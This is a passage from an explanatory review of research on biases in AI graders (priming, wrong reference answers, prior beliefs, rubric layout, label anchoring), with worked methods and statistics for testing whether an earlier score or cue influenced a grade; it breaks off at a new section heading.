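Temkit wrote all the test items. Five outside annotators later sorted them into good, borderline and bad. Their agreement was moderate overall (0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but only 0.28 for code, the topic with the largest effect. The overall effect size doesn't depend on these labels, but it does depend on the choice of items, and differences between items explained more of the variation in the scores than differences between models did.

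### Threshold priming

Search engine researchers studied batch grading earlier. In 2013, Falk Scholer and colleagues found that people who first judged irrelevant documents rated later ones more highly than people who first judged relevant ones. The first documents seem to set a threshold for the rest, an effect known as threshold priming.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, looked for the same effect in language models. For ten search queries, they took passages that human assessors had rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Each batch began with four or eight passages, all rated 0 or all rated 3, followed by four or eight rated 2. The passages rated 2 were the same in both versions. The model scored the whole batch in a single reply, so its earlier scores were in its context when it produced each later one.

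GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and a model that the paper calls both GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave later passages higher scores when the batch began with irrelevant passages. For the query "how long is life cycle of flea", GPT-3.5's average score for the later passages was 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight perfect ones. With eight later passages, GPT-4's gap, averaged over the ten queries, was about half a point after four opening passages and about three-quarters of a point after eight. GPT-3.5's gap also widened, so the number of opening passages may matter more at this scale than Temkit's flat results suggest.

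Llama 2 70B was less predictable. It showed the usual effect in batches of four and four, no effect in batches of four and eight, and a slight reversal in batches of eight and eight.

The models never scored the later passages alone, so the experiment can't show whether good openings lowered the scores, poor openings raised them, or both. It also doesn't separate the effect of the earlier scores from that of the earlier passages. A model might mark a passage down because it has just written several 3s, or because it has just read several better passages. Temkit's histories have the same ambiguity, because each verdict came with its item.

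Threshold priming is a contrast effect, in which a grade moves away from what came before. On the reading given above, Temkit's results also suggest contrast, because "yes" answers rose more after a run of rejections than after a run of approvals. The approval decisions that Yao and colleagues studied instead moved towards the labels on past cases, but mostly when those cases were near-copies of the new request. A model may follow a near-copy as a precedent but use a merely related item as a standard of comparison. No experiment described here has tested that explanation directly.

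A follow-up by some of the same researchers tried to reduce priming by giving the grader a personality (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*). They told each of three models to judge like someone with, for example, high openness or low conscientiousness, and used 49 queries and eight batch designs.

The results varied by model. A highly agreeable personality narrowed the gap in all eight designs for both Llama 3 models but in none for GPT-3.5. Low neuroticism was the most consistent, narrowing the gap in six of eight designs for every model. The paper reports how many designs improved but not by how much. It also did not test accuracy, so smaller gaps may not mean better grades. Low conscientiousness did as well overall as low neuroticism, which is a reason for caution because most people would want a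 careful assessor.

### When are relevance labels independent of earlier documents?

Some of the literature on search presents freedom from this problem as an advantage of language models. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a human judge's threshold can shift after an unusually good document, then states that labels from language models are independent of the documents seen previously. Falk Scholer, a co-author, also found threshold priming in people.

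The claim is correct for the kind of grading they did. Their basic prompt contains the rating scale, one query, one passage and a request for a single number. If each prompt is sent separately, with no conversation history or stored notes, no other passage can influence the label through the prompt. Temkit recommends the same arrangement, a fresh conversation for every item.

The labels are independent of one another because the model judges each passage in a separate request, and that independence is lost when someone puts twenty passages into one request to save money. Readers of a published set of labels may not be able to tell which method produced it, and two research teams could use the same model and rating scale but get labels that depend on one another in different ways. Separate requests also remove only the influence of other passages. Alaofi and colleagues found that many models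 were more likely to call an irrelevant passage relevant if someone had inserted the words of the query into it.

### Several criteria in one reply

Carry-over can also happen within a single item. Graders often score an essay on accuracy, clarity and style in one reply, so the accuracy score is already in the context window when the model produces the clarity score. A low first score could lower the others. Psychologists call this kind of carry-over in people the halo effect.

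Temkit used one question per item and the threshold-priming experiments collected one score per passage, so neither measures whether a score on one criterion affects later scores for the same item. A suitable test would keep the essay the same and change the first score or the order of the criteria.

Some systems are designed to avoid this problem. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that accepts several questions about a text in one request and returns a score for each without writing any text. They say Jev answers the questions independently, but they did not test this. They ensured independence in the two open models they used for comparison by putting each question in a separate prompt. When those models rated a response on five qualities, no rating could affect another, but the model had to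 process the response again for each rating.

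## What happens when the grader is given a reference answer or a rubric with hints?

Unlike an earlier score, a reference answer or a rubric (the list of criteria and score levels in many grading prompts) is there for the grader to use. The question is whether the grader uses it as intended.

A grader can follow a reference or hint blindly, for example by failing a good summary because it covers different points from the reference summary. It can also ignore the reference and grade based on what it learned in training. The most detailed experiment concerns graders that ignore the reference.

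### Thirteen graders and a wrong answer key

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and checked whether graders still marked answers according to the reference. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, and about 1,000 from each of three public sets: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science).

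In a random swap, the new reference was the answer to another question in the same set, matched by type, such as a person for a person or a number for a number. For example, the reference for "who is mowgli's main enemy in the jungle book" changed from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with the graders' own knowledge.

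GPT-4o then wrote two answers to each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one agreeing with the swapped reference. Each grader judged both answers against both references, using a widely used prompt from OpenAI. A grader that marks by the reference should give these verdicts:

| Reference in the prompt | Answer agrees with the original | Answer agrees with the swap |
|---|---|---|
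| Original | Correct | Incorrect |
| Swapped | Incorrect | Correct |

Accuracy with each reference is the share of verdicts that match the relevant row of this table. The accuracy gap is the difference between the two:

$$\text{gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{original}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{swapped}}$$

A gap near zero means the grader does the comparison equally well whether the reference is true or false. Since half the answers in each row should pass, a grader that rejected everything would be 50% accurate.

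### Some graders reject everything, others accept everything

The gap was largest for random swaps on SciQ, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The table shows eight of the 13 graders and the share of answers each accepted when the reference was wrong.

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted answers that matched the swapped reference (ideal: 100%) | Accepted answers that contradicted it (ideal: 0%) |
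|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 25% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47% | 77% |

Lee and colleagues describe the graders as disregarding the reference. That fits Qwen-2.5-72B, which accepted 77% of the true answers when the reference contradicted them. It doesn't fit GPT-4o, which accepted 96% of the true answers when the reference agreed with them and only about 15% when it didn't. GPT-4o usually passed an answer only if it fitted both the reference and what the model had learned, and hardly any answer could fit both when the reference was false.

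The small thinking model, Qwen-3-4B, did the opposite and passed most answers that fitted either one. If a school's answer key contradicted the models' training on a question, GPT-4o would fail nearly everyone on that question and Qwen-3-4B would pass nearly everyone. The accuracy figures of 49.8% and 58.3% don't show this difference.

Random swaps on SciQ are an extreme case. With plausible swaps on the same questions, the 13 graders lost between 1.3 and 22.0 points. With plausible swaps on FreshQA, 11 of the 13 lost no more than two points. Plausible swaps are closer to what happens in practice, where a reference is more likely to conflict with a model's knowledge because a fact has changed than because the reference is an implausible answer.

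It is also debatable whether a grader should follow a false reference. Question sets contain mistakes, and a grader that overrides a mistaken reference may be right about the facts. Lee and colleagues reply that a grader in this setting should apply the reference, whatever it has learned elsewhere. Their argument is strongest when the score is meant to measure agreement with the reference. If a grader sometimes applies the reference and sometimes its own knowledge, the total measures neither agreement with the reference nor factual accuracy, and readers can't tell which standard the grader used for each answer.

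### Does a more capable grader follow the reference?

The paper concludes that greater capacity does not solve the problem. Its results support this for size alone. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 42.3 points and Qwen-2.5-72B, about ten times larger, lost 57.6.

But GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any question set with either kind of swap, so the statement that all the graders show "substantial accuracy drops" is wrong. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, also did far better than the ordinary version. It lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version, and no more than 7.2 on the other sets. The thinking version of the 4B model improved much less on SciQ, losing 40.0 points instead of 44.3. Trained reasoning may therefore help mainly in larger models, although two pairs of models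 are too few to establish that. The study includes no model later than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, so GPT-4o's large losses are a poor guide to current flagship graders.

Prompting GPT-4o, an older model, to reason step by step before its verdict had mixed results. Its gap on SciQ grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps but shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. The researchers read 50 cases in which GPT-4o had graded correctly without written reasoning and incorrectly with it. In all 50, its reasoning drew on outside knowledge. In the *Jungle Book* case, GPT-4o wrote that the candidate answer repeated an incorrect reference and that the right answer was Shere Khan, so it marked the answer incorrect.

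Directly instructing the grader to judge only by the reference worked better, but still left a gap of 34.1 points. Worked examples with swapped references made no real difference, with a gap of 49.2 points.

### How earlier learning gets into the grade

One explanation for these failures is that the graders can't reliably compare an answer with a reference. To test this, Lee and colleagues asked each grader the questions without any reference and selected the ones it answered differently from the original reference. They then used the grader's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared.

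The task and prompt were unchanged. The main difference was that the new reference agreed with the answer the model would have given anyway. A grader that couldn't do the comparison would have failed here too, so the trouble in the other conditions must come largely from the reference conflicting with what the model had learned.

This test has a weakness. The original reference contradicts the grader's own answer on these questions, so a grader that always preferred its own knowledge should have done worse with the original reference, reversing the gap. But Lee and colleagues report nearly identical accuracy with both references. Perhaps the graders were unsure on these questions, or both answers were defensible. One question, for example, asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

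Other results support the same conclusion, however. Graders did worse when the swapped reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure one. A model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out. The gap was also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. If a model's training had included the labels later used to check it, those labels could affect its grades in the same way.

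### Marking by agreement

What a grader learned earlier can also affect its grades when it has no reference answer. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models rate how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were single-sentence claims with no evidence. "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" scored 6, but human raters gave both a 1.

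Among the dozen models with published figures, the average score gap between a claim the researchers classed as harmful and its negation ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. DeepSeek v3.2, one of the newer models, had a gap of 2.51. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement, but none removed the gap for harmful claims or misinformation.

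A true claim might really be more persuasive than a false one, which would make the higher scores reasonable. To rule this out, the team invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him and another copy on 836 that criticised him. Since there are no real facts about Anvik, any change in the model's ratings had to come from the training.

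After training on the praise, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6. After training on the criticism, the rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. The reported average shifts were smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points. The training was heavy, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism, so the experiment shows that learned opinions can shift ratings but not how much ordinary exposure would shift them.

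The effect probably grows when developers train a model on people's preferences. Tülu 3 is an open model with published versions from successive training stages. Its gap on misinformation rose from 2.44 points after training on example responses to 3.29 after training on pairs of better and worse responses, then stayed roughly the same after the next stage.

Zahraei and colleagues found similar results in tasks closer to everyday grading. A well-written essay with a harmful conclusion scored lower for quality than an otherwise identical essay without one, by 3.40 points with Gemma-2-9B and 0.24 with Llama-3.1-8B. In a fact-checking task, the prompt included a document that supported a false claim, which is much like giving a grader a swapped reference. Gemma-2-9B overrode the document in 90% of cases and OLMo-3-7B in 19%. A developer might want a model to override a document that recommends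 bleach, but a teacher who asks for a mark on essay structure gets one that partly reflects whether the model accepts the essay's conclusion.

### When graders trust a reference or hint too much

A grader can also fail in the opposite way, by following a hint despite having good evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies graders that can use tools to inspect the work. In its opening example, a system had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt also contained a false note from an "expert" pre-screening, the grader again confirmed all 200 rows, but it gave 0.70 and failed the work. The example shows that a misleading hint can change a grader's judgement even when the grader has checked the facts, though one example can't show how often this happens.

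A correct reference can still mislead a grader. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a company preprint, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what graders saw when they looked for errors in texts. For news summaries, seeing the original article increased the share of a grader's complaints that pointed at real errors. Adding a correct reference summary next to the article removed 82% of that increase. With the reference summary alone, the grader did no better than with neither (a balanced accuracy of 0.552 compared with 0.565, where guessing gives 0.5).

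This is probably because an article can have many good summaries. If a summary mentions a true detail that the reference leaves out, a grader that relies on the reference may mark the detail as an error. But Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. A reference answer is therefore safest when every correct answer has to agree with it.

### Score labels and the layout of a rubric

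Rubrics can also contain hints, such as scored examples. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began their study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, after they added one example of a 4-point response to the grading prompt for a financial advice assistant and the scores of unrelated responses shifted. The shift was unintended but not necessarily harmful, since developers sometimes add scored examples to keep scoring consistent.

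The team then tested five graders on four collections of responses, the largest with 2,780. The standard prompt listed the score levels from 1 to 5 and contained no reference answer. Other versions listed the levels from 5 to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer marked as worth 5. The responses and the wording of the criteria stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of scores in the largest collection, BiGGen Bench, that differed from those given under the standard prompt.

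| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters for levels | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals for levels | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer worth 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

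Most changes were small. When GPT-4o was given the levels listed from 5 to 1, scores changed by an average of 0.29 points across all responses, and by about 1.2 points among those that changed at all. The published figures don't show how often scores change when the standard prompt is run twice, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the layout.

The order and names of the levels also had little effect on how well GPT-4o agreed with people. Its correlation with human scores was 0.567 with the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four layout changes. The paper recommends unconventional layouts, such as letters or a descending order, but the gains are mostly a few hundredths of a point and differ by model. Roman numerals slightly raised GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench but lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.542 to 0.514. The paper also warns that random order harms every grader,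 but GPT-4o's correlation on BiGGen Bench was highest with it.

A test of how an earlier score influences the grader needs to use the same layout in the prompts with and without the score. If the rubric is also arranged differently in the prompt with the score, a fifth of the grades might change for that reason alone.

The reference answer worth 5 changed the most scores for four of the five graders, but these changes were largely improvements. On both collections with human scores, graders were at or near their most accurate when given a full-mark reference, probably because a good reference gives the grader useful information.

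Li and colleagues also tried reference answers worth 1 to 4 points. DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models then gave grades closer to the reference's own score, so a reference worth 2 led to more 2s. This effect resembles anchoring on an earlier score, except that the score belonged to a different answer to the same question.

The cause of the pull is uncertain. The researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write a new reference for each score level, so a reference worth 2 was both labelled "2" and written to be poor. The grader might have responded to the label or to the text. Attaching different labels to the same text would separate the two effects.

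### Rubrics written from the expected answer

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* notes that some developers write the rubric itself from a reference answer when training models. Suppose an exam asks why a bridge collapsed, and the reference answer gives metal fatigue and poor inspection as the causes. A rubric based on it might award a point for each. The grader never sees the reference answer but still marks by its content, so a pupil who argues convincingly for a design fault gets no points.

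No experiment described here compares such rubrics with ones written independently. The results with news summaries suggest that they would do the most harm where good answers vary. Clear criteria are still worth having. Kumar and colleagues varied four parts of the prompt and found that stating the requirements reduced false error reports the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer.

The problem is worse if someone writes the rubric after reading the responses. A line such as "weak answers confuse mass with weight" may describe one script that the teacher has already failed. The rubric then contains the teacher's verdict on that script, so if the AI grader agrees with the teacher, its judgement isn't independent.

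### When references improve grading

The eleven open models in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, whose scores improved with a reference answer, also chose directly between two responses. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. On five sets of human judgements, the models agreed with people 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and no reference. Agreement rose to 74.0% with a reference and little guidance, and to 79.1% with instructions to check facts against the reference and compare each response with it. The researchers' own best prompt without a reference reached 73.7%, so most of the gain came from combining a reference with guidance on using it.

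Weaker graders gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama-3.1-70B, already at 85.2%, rose to 85.9%.

The graders also agreed with one another more often, in 81.4% of comparisons instead of 76.6%. The paper treats this as a benefit of shared grounding. But graders that share a reference also share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

When no trustworthy reference answer exists, a grader can write its own. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions from 21 tasks, including mathematics, multiple-choice exams and writing, and then judge other models' answers to the same questions. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, every grader marked too many answers as correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points overall. The alternative method added the grader's own earlier answer to the prompt as the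 reference.

This strengthened the link between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly. The correlation between the two, after allowing for whether the other model's answer was right, rose by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary reasoning only for models that could answer more than half the questions themselves. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to differ elsewhere.

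When a grader writes its own reference answer before seeing the response, the response can't influence that answer. But the answer can still reflect things the model has learned wrongly, and a grader with a wrong answer may fail a correct response. The method therefore makes most sense in subjects where someone has already measured how well the grader answers the questions.

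## How do you test whether a grade was influenced?

To test whether an earlier score influences a grader, the grader has to grade the same work with and without that score. Routine audits can leave this step out. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes Google's method for auditing LLM graders, which is to run the grader several times on the same output, compare its verdicts with human ones, and use more than one grader. A grader that copied a human mark from its prompt could pass all three checks, because it would give the same grade every time and agree with both the human marker and any other grader that copied the same mark.

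### A basic test

Suppose a school uses an AI grader to score essays from 0 to 5, and the first marker's score sometimes stays in the file. The school could test for influence as follows:

1. Choose a set of essays and keep them fixed, along with the model version, the settings and the marking criteria. Include plenty of borderline essays, because earlier verdicts tend to have the most effect on those.
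2. Grade every essay blind, with no earlier score in the prompt, and then do it again. The differences between the two blind runs show how much the grades vary by chance.
3. Draw an earlier score at random for each essay, from the whole scale, and put it where the real score would appear.
4. Grade every essay with its random score in the prompt, using a separate request for each essay so that no grade carries over to the next.
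5. Compare each essay's new grade with its own blind grades.

The scores in step 3 need to be random because real scores depend on the quality of the essays. If the weak essays all had low scores, a gap in grades between the low-score and high-score groups might reflect the quality of the essays. An even better design is to grade each essay once with a high score in the prompt and once with a low one.

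The second blind run is needed even at temperature zero, a setting that many people assume removes chance from a model's output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a small test of this assumption. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, with identical prompts. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs, but its verdicts varied on the other ten. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of the pairs. Someone who ran this grader once without a cue and once with one could attribute changes to the cue that would have happened anyway.

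A grader that gave every essay a 4 would also pass the test, since no earlier score could change its grade. The school therefore also needs to test changes that should affect the grade. For example, it could insert serious errors into a few good essays and check that their grades fall. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both kinds of test. Its new layouts and paraphrases should leave the verdict unchanged, while its other edits should reverse it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) traces this pairing to the behavioural testing of language models, where testers check that irrelevant changes have no effect and that relevant ones move the output in the expected direction.

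### Which cues to compare

A single comparison between blind and exposed grades can show that the added text had an effect, but not which part of it was responsible. Tapwal and colleagues used five conditions to narrow down the cause. Their graders, five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little reason to prefer either. The labels attributed one summary to an LLM and the other to older summarising software.

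The table lists their conditions and adds a control that most studies lack.

| Condition | What the prompt contains | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No label | Which verdicts the grader gives anyway |
| True label | The correct label | How far a correct label changes the verdict |
| Flipped label | The opposite label | Whether the grader follows a label that is wrong |
| Placebo label | A credible badge with no useful information | Whether any official-looking label has an effect |
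| Flipped, then corrected | The opposite label, then the correct one after the first verdict | Whether the grader revises its verdict after a correction |
| Irrelevant number | The same layout and number, with a meaning unrelated to quality | Whether the meaning of the score matters, or only the extra text |

Showing a grader a flipped label tests whether it copies, because a grader that copies will repeat the wrong label, while one that judges well will still give the right verdict. If they see only the true label, both graders will give the same verdict.

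A test that corrects a flipped label should also include a control in which the grader is asked again without the correction, to show how often verdicts change anyway. With a prompt that asked for a direct verdict, the five graders changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the correction, and Tapwal and colleagues took this as a sign of strong anchoring on labels. But Mistral-7B, which changed 76%, had chosen the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with flipped labels, and the corrected labels favoured that same summary. If both results come from the same comparisons, every change Mistral made went against the corrected label, so following the correction cannot explain its 76%. It may have changed its answers simply because it was asked again.

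A control with an irrelevant number matters most when the cue is a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues had no such control in their main experiment, so the effect of the score alone is unknown. A matched prompt would change only "Prior score: 2.0" to something like "Template version: 2.0". If the grade falls equally far with both prompts, the meaning of the score is not responsible.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports four experiments in which irrelevant information barely changed most graders' F1 scores for judging whether requests and responses were safe. This doesn't show that individual verdicts were unaffected. F1 summarises accuracy over a whole set of items, so it can stay the same while verdicts change, as long as the new mistakes and the new corrections balance out.

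### Checking a published measure

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect of a label with a measure called label-anchoring in outcomes (LAO). It compares the verdicts in a labelled condition with those in the blind condition. Let $F$ be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary that the label favours, $O$ the increase for the other summary, and $T$ the increase in ties. A share that falls counts as zero. Then

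$$\text{LAO} = \frac{F}{F + O + T}$$

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers assumed that a label favours whichever summary it attributes to an LLM.

LAO is the fraction of the movement that goes towards the label, so it does not show how much movement there was. This is a particular problem when the grader never declares a tie, because the two remaining shares then add up to 100%. If one rises, the other must fall, so LAO can only be 1 or 0. It would be 1.00 whether 1 verdict out of 1,000 moved towards the label or 500 did.

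The graders never declared a tie when asked for a direct verdict. All five had an LAO of 1.00 with true labels and about 0 with flipped ones. Tapwal and colleagues interpret this as maximal anchoring on true labels and negligible anchoring on misleading ones, but the counts in their appendix suggest another explanation. The table shows how often each grader chose the first summary. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, split the change from the blind condition into a part that is the same for both sets of labels and a part that reverses when the labels are flipped.

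| Grader | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Shared shift (points) | Shift that follows the labels (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 34 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 29 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 49 | 0 |

Most of the change is a shift towards the first summary, which occurs with either set of labels. The true labels favoured the first summary and the flipped labels favoured the second, so the same shift counted as anchoring with true labels and as resistance with flipped ones. Only Gemma and Llama show any sign of responding to how the summaries were labelled. Mistral and Zephyr always chose the first summary in both conditions, so a small response to the labels could have gone unnoticed.

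A preference for the "LLM" label could also explain the similar results in both conditions, if the labels were never really swapped. Parts of the appendix describe the first summary as still having that label in the flipped condition. The appendix also describes the flipped results as "strong anchoring", whereas the main text calls them negligible.

LAO can also make a steady grader look bad. When Qwen2.5-7B had to write down evidence before choosing, true labels moved its verdicts by only about one percentage point, but its LAO was 0.77. Tapwal and colleagues also report the size of the shift towards the label, which is more informative than LAO. That figure is most useful when it is given for both the true and the flipped conditions, with a margin of error. The paper gives no margins of error.

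### Estimating how often a grader copies

When the cue is a label, the results can be turned into a rough estimate of copying. Suppose an exposed grader copies the label with probability $c$ and otherwise judges exactly as it would have done blind. Let $B$ be the share of blind verdicts that match the label and $E$ the share of exposed verdicts that match it. Then $E = c + (1 - c)B$, which gives

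$$c = \frac{E - B}{1 - B}$$

GPT-4.1's verdicts on the company data from Kapetanovic and colleagues provide two examples, one for each group of messages.

| | Classifier right, wrong label planted | Classifier wrong, its own label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 219 | 222 |
| Blind verdicts matching the label | 11.42% | 65.77% |
| Exposed verdicts matching the label | 18.72% | 81.53% |
| Estimated copying | 8% | 46% |

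The last row is calculated from the published figures and depends on the assumption above; the researchers do not report it. Applying the formula to their margin of error for the first group gives a range of about 4% to 13%.

The formula corrects for how many verdicts could still change to match the label. Agreement with the label rose by 7 points in the first group and 16 in the second. But in the second group, about two-thirds of the blind verdicts already matched the label, so only the remaining third could change, and nearly half of those did.

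The same data can be used to check the assumption that the grader copies at random. If it does, every verdict other than the label should become rarer by the same proportion. In the second group, correct verdicts fell from 48 to 25 (48%) and verdicts for the third label fell from 28 to 16 (43%), both close to the estimated 46%. In the first group, correct verdicts fell by 10%, close to the estimated 8%, but verdicts for the other wrong label rose from 27 to 28.

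The assumption therefore works reasonably well within each group, but no single rate fits both. This may be partly because the classifier's real mistakes were more believable than labels planted at random. An estimate of $c$ describes only the grader, kind of cue and set of items used to measure it.

The formula also doesn't show what happens inside the model. GPT-4.1 might have copied the label on some messages, or given it a little weight on all of them, which would change the verdict only in close cases.

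The same approach works when the cue is a number. In Preiss and Yang's peer-review experiment, the match rate was 31.9%, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the formula gives a copying rate of about 9%.

### Comparing each item with itself

Essays usually differ from one another by much more than a cue changes their grades. A paired test removes this variation by comparing each essay's exposed grade with its own blind grade. For numerical scores, this means averaging the differences. For verdicts such as pass or fail, a common choice is McNemar's test, which looks only at the items whose verdict changed. If $a$ verdicts moved towards the cue and $b$ moved away from it, the test statistic is

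$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|a - b| - 1)^2}{a + b}$$

Suppose the verdicts on 32 of 200 essays change after the school adds an earlier result to the prompt, 24 towards that result and 8 away from it. The statistic is $15^2 / 32$, or about 7.0. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the earlier result probably had an effect. If 16 had moved each way, the same number of verdicts would have changed, but there would be no evidence of a shift towards the earlier result.

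Some published measures count changes in only one direction. Zhou and colleagues report the share of correct verdicts that became wrong after they added a misleading feature, such as an authoritative tone or a claim about majority opinion. They also publish the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% of correct verdicts became wrong. But while 288 of its verdicts went from right to wrong, 243 went from wrong to right, and McNemar's test did not show a clear difference between the two counts ($p = 0.056$). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

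Another design swaps the labels instead of using a blind condition. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) labels one response as human and the other as an LLM's, then swaps the labels and counts how many verdicts change. Both prompts contain the same amount of text, so the mere presence of labels cannot explain a change. Verdicts can also change by chance, so this design still needs a repeated run with nothing swapped. The experiments used 100 pairs for each cue and dataset. If 20 of 100 verdicts changed, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 29%, which is too wide to rank graders that differ by only a few percentage points.

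### Why repeated calls are not new items

Grading the same essay 100 times gives a precise average for that essay, but it does not show whether the cue would have the same effect on other essays. If a study treats every grade as a separate observation, its margin of error will be far too small.

The design effect measures how much information is lost. For $m$ observations per item,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC}$$

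The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between items. If the ICC is 0, observations of the same item are no more alike than observations of different items. If it is 1, observations of the same item are identical, so repeating them adds no information. The number of observations divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, or how many independent observations would be equally informative.

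Suppose the school makes 100 paired comparisons for each of 20 essays, 2,000 in all, and the ICC of the changes in grade is 0.5. The design effect is 50.5, so the 2,000 comparisons give about as much information as 40 independent ones. If the school instead made 10 comparisons for each of 200 essays, the total would still be 2,000, but at the same ICC the design effect would be 5.5 and the effective sample size about 364.

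Temkit had 8,387 bias scores for 63 test items, about 133 per item. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.066, but with so many scores per item the design effect was still about 9.7. Temkit reports an effective sample size of about 870.

The formula is a rule of thumb. A more direct method is to resample whole items. A computer repeatedly draws a random set of items, some more than once, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of the results gives the margin of error. In Temkit's data, this method produced an interval about twice as wide as one that treated all the scores as independent. The formula implies an interval about three times as wide, so 870 may be too pessimistic.

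Kapetanovic and colleagues also resampled whole tasks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's interval stayed wide despite roughly 24,000 calls. Using more than 20 texts would have narrowed it, but making more calls would hardly have helped.

### A flat response does not prove independence

Varying the earlier score and checking whether the new grade follows it can miss some kinds of influence. If the grade is the same with an earlier score of 1 as with 3.9, the grader may be ignoring the score, or both scores may have made the grade equally lower than it would have been with no score shown.

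Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary to grade and warned it to disregard earlier scores. Across four earlier scores, the grade fell by only 0.007 points for each extra point in the earlier score, whereas without the warning it rose by 0.267. The size of the earlier score therefore had almost no effect once the warning was added, but the average grade was still almost half a point lower when the prompt included an earlier score (4.04) than when it had only the warning (4.50).

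Comparing only average grades can miss the influence of earlier scores. If high earlier scores raise grades and low ones reduce them by the same amount, the average will match that of blind grading even though every grade has moved. A test therefore needs a blind condition, in which the grader sees no earlier score, and at least two conditions with different earlier scores, preferably one on each side of the pass mark.

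### Searching for an unsuspected cue

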